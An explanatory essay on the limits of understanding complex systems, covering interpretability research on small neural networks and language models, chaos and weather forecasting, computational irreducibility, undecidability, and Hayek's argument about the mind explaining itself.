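Nanda and colleagues first tested whether the formula matches the network's output. They fitted a sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, to the scores the network gives all 113 candidate answers to each of the 12,769 sums. The fit accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

They also changed the network to test whether it depends on the parts they had identified. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise. They could describe 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with formulas that each use only one frequency. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3 per cent and didn't change any answers.

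The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise the sums they have seen and much later suddenly begin to get unseen ones right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the frequencies they had identified through training. The circuit (a part of a network that is claimed to carry out an identifiable step or task) began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and grew steadily until about 9,400, while the network still failed on unseen sums. Its answers improved only after that, as training removed the memorised sums, so the sudden improvement followed a gradual change inside the network.

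Even so, 79 neurons didn't fit the single-frequency description well. More seriously, the formulas described the inputs and outputs of the main layer of neurons but not how the neurons turn those inputs into outputs.

### Clock or pizza?

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks may not all add in the same way. They named the algorithm above the "clock" and trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they held the attention constant. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much information to take from each input. The clock needs attention to vary to multiply cosines and sines, so these networks had to add in a different way.

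Zhong and colleagues called the alternative the "pizza". The network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

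The two algorithms therefore give different scores. With w = 360° × k / 59,

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single frequencies in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. With only one frequency left, the network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed completely for pairs certain distances apart, as the pizza formula predicts. A network with ordinary attention had no such failures.

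This still didn't explain how the neurons get from the midpoint to the answer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that they do something like what students do when they estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and together they approximate

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

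where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the clock score. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles differed from the exact area by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Yip and colleagues also found that the label "pizza" was only partly right. The network's full output fits the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, because of weaker signals at twice the main frequencies. These signals help most when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in the same way from different random starting points. In 100 of them, the frequencies entering and leaving every neuron matched as expected, and in 78 of those 100, the angles also matched closely.

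Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a group centred at McGill University, questioned whether the clock exists at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and compared the activity entering the main layer of neurons. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, the points for all the sums formed the same filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on the rim. The group concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

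*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all these networks follow one general plan, which resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. In the table above, 45 is a good candidate at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 but a poor one at the other two.

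Much of the 2023 explanation survives. The networks do place numbers on circles at a few frequencies, and their scores do peak at the right answer. But the account of the second of the four steps, in which the networks combine the two numbers, has changed. That step is a large part of the algorithm, and the algorithm's discoverers had described the network as fully reverse-engineered. Finding the error took two years of work on one of the most studied small networks in the field.

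### When rival explanations pass the same tests

A network might also have several explanations that no test can tell apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for this in networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". A circuit could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The study reports that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm fit even the results of experiments that changed the network's internal activity.

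These networks may exaggerate the problem, since a function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases to test. The clock and the pizza both give the right answer to every sum, but they imply different levels of confidence when the numbers are far apart, so Zhong and colleagues could test them against each other. Some rival explanations may also be compatible. McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry out the same general plan, just as gears and transistors can both carry out addition in Marr's cash register.

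The study suggests that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict and control a network, even if these aren't unique. Such explanations would be enough for predictive understanding and much of functional understanding, but not for complete understanding, because someone who can't tell which of two algorithms a network uses doesn't yet know everything about it.

### Measuring understanding with proofs

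Most of these tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation of a network matches what the network computes. They average over many inputs, so they can miss rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input would prove this without an explanation, but the proof would be very long. Someone who understands the network can skip cases, so a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter guarantee, or both.

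They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks use a simple mechanism that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies whatever gets attention. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, such a network puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so it outputs 21.

There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible lists. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism. Three of them show the trade-off:

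| What the proof does | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the network on every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the way attention mixes its inputs to show that if the network is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full list. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, but it has to allow for the small effect of everything else.

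Small errors of this kind were the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each moving a score up or down by 1. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 10. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 100. Gross and colleagues found that the worst case for one component of the networks was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Some of their short proofs could guarantee only an accuracy of less than a thousandth of one per cent, although the networks are almost always right. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

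Proof length is a useful measure because, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, it favours explanations that are both simple and accurate. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues also got tighter guarantees for the networks that their explanation fitted better. But the measure is harsh, since an engineer can understand a bridge well without being able to prove that no combination of tiny flaws will bring it down. A weak guarantee therefore shows that an explanation is missing something, but not that it is wrong.

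Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the network that adds. They used their explanation to prove, without running every sum, that the rectangles are off by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The real error is 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles.

### Circuits in language models

A language model does too many things to explain all at once, so researchers usually pick one task and look for the circuit behind it. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a well-known example from GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They explain this with three groups of attention heads (units that move information from one word to another). The first group detects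 that "John" appears twice, the second steers attention away from the repeated name, and the third copies the remaining name.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head has nearly 200,000 weights, so the circuit has about five million, but the explanation gives only the role of each head. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of the other heads with its average over similar sentences, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name. They said that their tests also pointed to gaps in the explanation.

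In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get smaller circuits by forcing most of a model's weights to stay at zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

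One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's, which determines the closing mark.

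Gao and colleagues used a stricter test than the one in 2022. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution, so the rest of the model could no longer supply information about the task. The circuit still did the task almost perfectly. When they instead removed only the circuit's nodes, performance became much worse.

A second circuit let them predict a mistake. The circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the model should close a long list with one bracket when it needs two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers couldn't answer new what-if questions like this one from the chip analyses.

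Gao and colleagues are confident about how the model closes quotations, but this is only one of the many tasks it can do. The four main components of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues left out other parts with more than 1,200. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

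Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a change to a node in the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. In an early test, such a change made an ordinary model much more likely to close a double quotation with a single quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not the case in ordinary models.

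### Circuit tracing in large models

The best-known method for understanding models that people use is circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. They train a substitute for part of the model, built from millions of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Then, for a given prompt, they graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

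The substitute only approximates the original model. In the research model used to develop the method, it predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt to make up the difference, and nobody has explained what the correction contains. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of the computation.

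Gao and colleagues raise two further problems with circuit tracing. It doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to what they do, although later work has made some progress. It also gives clear results only for one prompt at a time, because the connections between features are very noisy when described across all prompts. So a graph can explain how a model answered one question without showing what it would do with a slightly different one. For large models, no method yet offers both the clear circuits found in sparse models and the broader reach of circuit tracing.

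### A short recipe with a long result

Much of this pattern is what we would expect if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a trained network may have no short description, although its training code does. We may then understand how a network came about but not the network itself. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink networks that recognise objects in photographs. At the time, researchers couldn't readily get these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't make sense of the smaller versions either.

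The modular addition network fits the argument because its task is simple. Its weights take up about 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each, while a table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. The rule for modular addition fits on one line, and the five frequencies and the score formula need only a few more. These lines leave out the exact weights and the small errors that made the proofs so weak. The network can therefore be understood very well without being understood completely.

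The same case counts against their advice to study learning instead of the finished network. Every researcher in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms understood the training code, but that didn't settle the question. Nothing in the code specifies circles, and the frequencies vary from one training run to the next. Nanda and colleagues learned something important about training only after they had worked out what the finished network does and knew which frequencies to track.

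The sparse models support Lillicrap and Kording's view better. Gao and colleagues changed the recipe, which they understood, so that it produced a network with shorter descriptions. They didn't find a new way to read an ordinary network. The change made the network less capable for the same amount of computation, as we would expect if some of what a network learns can't be made simple.

For language models, their argument seems strongest for the arbitrary facts that a model has to store, and weaker for the mechanisms that use them, which can be understood without knowing every fact. In the sparse models, one circuit closes a quotation by copying whichever mark opened it. Another records whether a variable is a set or a piece of text and looks this up later. Each circuit has a short description that covers many cases. Nobody knows how much of a large model consists of mechanisms like these.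 Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", while Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually understand a network that recognises objects.

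## Do mathematical results make complex systems impossible to understand?

People who make the strongest claims about the limits of understanding often appeal to mathematics, usually to chaos, computational irreducibility or undecidability. All three ideas are important, but they limit particular kinds of prediction and still allow a good deal of understanding. Later sections discuss how Arthur Charlesworth applies such reasoning to the human mind and Roman Yampolskiy to advanced AI.

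### Chaos in one line

One simple rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. The biologist Robert May made rules like this well known in 1976 as simple models of animal populations. This one is chaotic, which means a tiny difference between two starting values grows exponentially until the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

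Suppose we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰. On average the error doubles at each step, so after n steps it is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Steps ahead | Approximate error |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 33 | 0.86 |

Since x stays between 0 and 1, the forecast is worthless by step 33. A measurement ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about three steps.

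A little trigonometry explains the doubling. If x = sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step doubles the angle, along with any error in it. The value after n steps is therefore sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle. A forecaster who knows this has the exact law and a formula that jumps straight to any step, and she still fails because she doesn't know the start precisely enough. If she somehow knew that it was exactly 0.3, she could forecast step 1,000 by carrying about 300 extra decimal places.

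She can also say a great deal without knowing the start. From almost any starting value, the doubling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, and the share of time that x spends below a value a is

(2/π) arcsin √a.

x is below 0.1 about 20.5 per cent of the time, but between 0.45 and 0.55, a range of the same width, only 6.4 per cent of the time. She can also predict that changing the 4 in the rule to a 2 would remove the chaos, and that x would then settle at 0.5 from any start between 0 and 1. Chaos limits one part of her predictive understanding, because she can't predict the exact value of x far ahead, but she still understands what the rule does and why.

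### How far ahead weather forecasts work

Weather is the best-known practical case. Forecasters often score a forecast by its anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score above 0.6 usually counts as useful. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather's forecasts of a standard measure of large-scale air pressure stay above 0.6 for 9.3 days.

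The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both AI and physics-based models. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) estimate that the AI models lead the physics-based ones by about a third of a day. The centre also runs ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. According to the centre, 2024 was the first year in which its ensemble forecasts of temperature in the lower atmosphere over Europe stayed above its own threshold of skill for more than ten days on average.

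The traditional limit for useful weather forecasts is about two weeks. Beyond that, as *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) explains, a physics-based forecast is no better than the seasonal average or a guess that today's weather will last. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. It also cites a more recent estimate that cutting current errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

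With the map, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same three steps, so there is no final limit to how far ahead we can predict. But in the atmosphere, very small errors occur in small, fast-changing features such as individual clouds, where they grow faster than large errors do. Each improvement therefore extends the forecast by less time than the one before, and the total can't exceed some finite number of days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

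Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week figure. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. With 61 starting dates in 2020, the forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses records of the weather being forecast. When they ran another model, Pangu-Weather, from starting conditions fitted to GraphCast in this way, its errors fell by only 21 per cent at best, so part of the adjustment was probably compensating for faults in GraphCast.

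*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, the atmosphere will seem more predictable than it is. The two-week figure may still be too low, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

None of this prevents meteorologists from understanding the weather. They can explain why a cold front brings rain and say how often it rains in October, though they can't say whether it will rain three weeks from Tuesday.

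### Systems that have to be run

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a different obstacle, which he called computational irreducibility. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines a system as irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to run all n of them. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) gives a slightly looser definition, in which a simulation needs roughly as many steps as the system itself. Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and thought this explained why scientists find them so hard to model.

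Wolfram worked mainly with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the cell's own value enters the calculation twice and cancels, so the cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1. The same is true of four steps and four places, eight steps and eight places, and every higher power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so we can reach step 1,000,000 in seven jumps.

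Rule 30 looks no more complicated. A cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. If the first row contains a single 1, that cell's values over time begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and show no obvious pattern. Wolfram thought that rules like this have no real shortcut, but nobody has proved it for rule 30.

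We know rule 30's starting state exactly, but we have no formula for its state at any later step. This is almost the reverse of the obstacle in the chaotic map, where we had such a formula but couldn't know the starting state exactly.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes that irreducibility lacked a robust formal definition and cites work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible may depend on how we represent it. Even if rule 30 is irreducible in the strongest sense, we could still predict it by running it on a faster machine. We could also answer some questions without running it at all. For example, a change to one cell can spread at most 100 cells to either side in 100 steps. But we would lack a quick way to find an arbitrary cell in an arbitrary row, which would limit predictive understanding of fine details.

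### Leaving out the details

Engineers predict how a gas behaves without following its molecules, and perhaps we can predict an automaton without following every cell. Rule 184, a crude model of traffic on a single lane, shows what a coarser description might look like. A 1 is a car, a 0 is empty road, and a car moves one place to the right if that place is free. Suppose we group the cells in pairs and record only whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars. We lose the position of each car, but we can still see empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and these three values follow a rule of their own.

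Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such descriptions of all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol. They accepted the result only if it satisfied

P(fᵀ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every starting row a. Here f is one step of the original rule, P replaces the blocks with symbols, g is one step of the coarse rule, and T is the number of original steps that one coarse step covers. In other words, running the system and then summarising it must give exactly the same result as summarising it first and running the summary.

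Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes into which Wolfram had sorted automata by their complexity. The 16 they failed with were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules you get from these by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They suspected that they had failed just because they lacked computing power. They had checked every way of reducing blocks of up to four cells to a single 0 or 1, and the number of useful ways grows from 65,534 for four cells to more than four billion for five.

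Their best example is rule 146, whose patterns look random. They grouped its cells in threes and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The coarse version follows rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step until it vanishes. If a row contains ten full blocks side by side, with blocks that aren't full on either side, the run vanishes in five coarse steps. Each coarse step covers three original steps, so we know without running rule 146 that the last of these full blocks will be gone after 15 steps.

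This description treats seven of the eight possible blocks as the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost detail. Some details are irrelevant even to the original system, because changing them makes no lasting difference to any cell. Others are relevant to that system. In rule 146, swapping one block for another with the same coarse symbol can start a disturbance that spreads without limit through the fine pattern but leaves the coarse pattern unchanged.

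A coarse rule can still be complicated, so the count of 240 doesn't show how many rules have simple descriptions. Some complicated rules reduce only to other complicated rules, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can imitate any computer given the right first row. Their simple description of rule 110 records only whether a block reads 01010. The rule can never produce that sequence, so the coarse prediction is that it won't appear after the start. They call this trivial themselves. *Prediction* (2010) therefore goes too far in reporting that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective.

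*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) describes a somewhat better case, an automaton with 14 possible values per cell that can imitate every other automaton. In one coarse version of it nothing ever changes, which correctly describes three kinds of structure that stay where they are. But the automaton's designers had left part of its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a way that made this coarse version work.

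So they did refute the inference that an irreducible system is unpredictable in every respect. But this doesn't settle whether irreducible systems usually have simple descriptions that are also useful, and they found no way to simplify rule 30, the standard example of a system without a shortcut.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Undecidability is a firmer result because it has a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. This question is now called the halting problem.

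Suppose someone had written such a program, H. We could then write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Now we give D its own text. If H outputs yes, meaning that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, meaning that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

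Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose we had a method that could always determine whether a program correctly adds two numbers. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P and then adds its own two inputs. The new program adds correctly if P stops and never gives an answer if P doesn't. Our method would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

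These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but we may still be able to understand any given one. Consider a program that starts with a whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0. It is easy to see that it always stops, because the number gets smaller every time. Programmers and automatic checkers prove similar things about much larger programs. Rice's theorem implies only that a checker must fail on some programs, for example by answering "don't know".

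A given program can still be hard to predict. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A programmer could write a program that tests the even numbers in order and stops at the first exception. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. We can't make that one prediction, but we know exactly what the program does, what it is for and how to change it, so we understand it very well in the functional sense.

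### Finite networks and the cost of checking

These impossibility results don't apply to an ordinary neural network. It performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If its inputs are bounded and have limited precision, there are finitely many of them, and someone with enough time could settle any question about its behaviour by trying them all. The same is true of a language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text, but not of one with access to unlimited memory.

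Nanda and colleagues could test every sum on their addition network because there were only 12,769. A network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. No computer could ever check them all, so we need a faster method, and there are good reasons to think that no method is fast for every network.

One reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let its inputs a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true, and suppose the puzzle requires "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". A unit that computes

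max(0, b − a − c)

gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. We can build one such unit for each condition in a puzzle and add up their outputs. The total is 0 only when the inputs satisfy every condition. So anyone who could quickly verify that a network's output never reaches 0 could also quickly tell whether such a puzzle has a solution. With 300 unknowns, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to consider. Computer scientists have looked for decades for a method that solves every puzzle of this kind quickly, and most of them believe that none exists.

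Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham obtained similar results for interpretability in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many versions of the search for circuits in simple layered networks are intractable, in some cases even when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest versions are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, still aims to find circuits automatically and with provable guarantees.

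Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. If the puzzles are as hard as they seem, any general method will be very slow on some networks, but a particular trained network need not be one of them. Knowing how a particular network works can greatly reduce the checking needed, as it did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues. This may well be much harder to do for large language models than for the small networks in that study. The theorems don't settle that question, so researchers need to study the models to find out.

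### When the lost details matter

Someone who draws strong conclusions from irreducibility can reasonably reply to Israeli and Goldenfeld that almost anything becomes predictable if we ask a vague enough question, and that the details we throw away may be the ones we care about.

This is right when the question is about the details. The coarse version of the traffic model shows where the jams are but not when a particular driver will get home. If someone set up rule 110 to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, she would learn nothing about the conjecture from the fact that 01010 never appears. Computers in general are a difficult case, because engineers build them so that a single digit can change everything that follows. For example, a program that checks passwords has to treat two passwords differently even if they differ by only one letter.

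It is also right when small details later change the large-scale picture. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition excludes this, because the coarse rule has to give the right coarse result whatever the details are. Real systems seldom meet that condition. In the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, a single stuck transistor often stopped a game from starting. In a weather forecast, an error in the position of a few clouds can spread to whole weather systems.

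Yet even in the atmosphere, leaving out details can improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour at a time. In the 24-hour version, which skips over fast changes, small errors grow slowly. In the one-hour version, they grow quickly, much as they do in a physics-based model, and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Part of this drop may instead come from the network's own mistakes adding up, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps.

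Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a much simpler system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything. The researchers' explanation is that a network given only the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones without the rapid growth of errors that comes with them.

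The same omission leads to wrong answers elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it "predicted" the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, so in reverse tiny errors grow very quickly and physical simulations fail almost at once. The network lasted longer because it had learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

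They regard the missing detail as an advantage for predicting large-scale weather days ahead, but as a defect for representing the physics of the atmosphere, probably most of all in long-term climate models. They also ask whether the missing detail helps explain why AI models do badly on extremes unlike anything in their training data. If so, a forecaster could trust such a model's pressure map for next week but have no good reason to trust its prediction of an unprecedented storm.

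## Can the human mind understand itself?

The physicist Emerson M. Pugh remarked around 1938, according to his son, that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Chaos and irreducibility can make any system hard to predict, but Pugh's remark is specifically about the human brain, which people study with their own brains.

O'Toole's *Modern Adage* (2016) traced the saying to a 1977 book by the son, George Edgin Pugh, and found that other writers credit the biologist Lyall Watson. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* attributes it to an IBM engineer, Emerson W. Pugh, who was about nine in 1938.

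The saying depends on an unstated premise. Let c be the complexity of a brain and u(c) the greatest complexity that such a brain can understand. Pugh is surely right that a simpler brain would also be worse at understanding things, so c and u(c) fall together. But his conclusion also requires

u(c) < c

for every possible brain, and he gives no reason to believe this. Suppose the rule were u(c) = c²/100. A brain of complexity 50 could understand things only up to 25, which excludes itself, but a brain of complexity 200 could understand things up to 400.

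*The Brain* (1998) quotes the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote that most brain researchers find the idea of a mind too complicated to understand itself "unjustifiably defeatist". Wilson is only reporting their opinion. Fourteen years after Pugh's remark, Friedrich Hayek had tried to prove the missing premise.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), argued roughly as follows:

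1. To perceive something is to classify it, which means responding to it differently from other things.
2. To explain something is to build a model of it in the brain, and this is a more elaborate kind of classification.
3. Anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.
4. A mind therefore can't explain anything as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

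By explanation, Hayek meant something close to the ability to answer what-if questions.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Hayek measured the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifier by the number of classes it can tell apart. Suppose a machine sorts objects by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are red. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so the machine needs 1,024 different responses to treat each combination separately.

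Suppose we want to classify such machines. For simplicity, let each machine either accept or reject each kind of object. A full description of one machine is then a list of 1,024 decisions, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, possible lists. A device that could tell all these machines apart would have to be vastly more complex than any of them. Hayek concluded that a more complex brain might be able to explain ours, but could not explain itself either.

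He also ruled out explaining the mind one piece at a time. In his view, a mental event, such as a sensation of red, is the kind of event it is because of its relation to all other mental events, so we can't fully explain one without explaining them all. This is the opposite of the near decomposability that Herbert Simon found in many complex systems.

### Explaining the principle

Hayek distinguished a detailed explanation from an "explanation of the principle", which covers only what all systems of a certain kind have in common. For example, most of us can explain how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, but we couldn't build a clock from this explanation or say where the hands of a particular clock will be at noon. Hayek thought we could give this kind of explanation of the brain, and offered his own theory as a sketch of one.

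Strictly speaking, Hayek added, every explanation is only an explanation of the principle, because it always leaves something out. We can usually add detail to an explanation of a clock until it covers whatever interests us. But we may know exactly how ocean waves form and still never predict the shape of a particular wave, because there are too many variables to measure. Hayek called this a practical limit, which we can hope to push back, and contrasted it with the absolute limit on explaining our own minds.

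In later work Hayek wrote about "pattern predictions", which predict the general kind of thing that will happen but not the details. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes his remark that it doesn't matter whether we call these pattern predictions or explanations of the principle. Either way, evidence can count against them. One of his examples was the theory of natural selection, which doesn't predict which species will evolve, but if horses began to give birth to foals with wings, that would be strong evidence against it.

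*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* separates two reasons why scientists may have to settle for a pattern. They may have a good theory but be unable to collect the data it requires, or the theory may leave so much open that even complete data wouldn't be enough. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek emphasised the shortage of data, arguing that economists can measure only some aspects of the events they have to explain. Both problems would be just as serious for a visitor from another planet studying human brains, so neither arises from the mind studying itself.

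### Does a small model have to fail?

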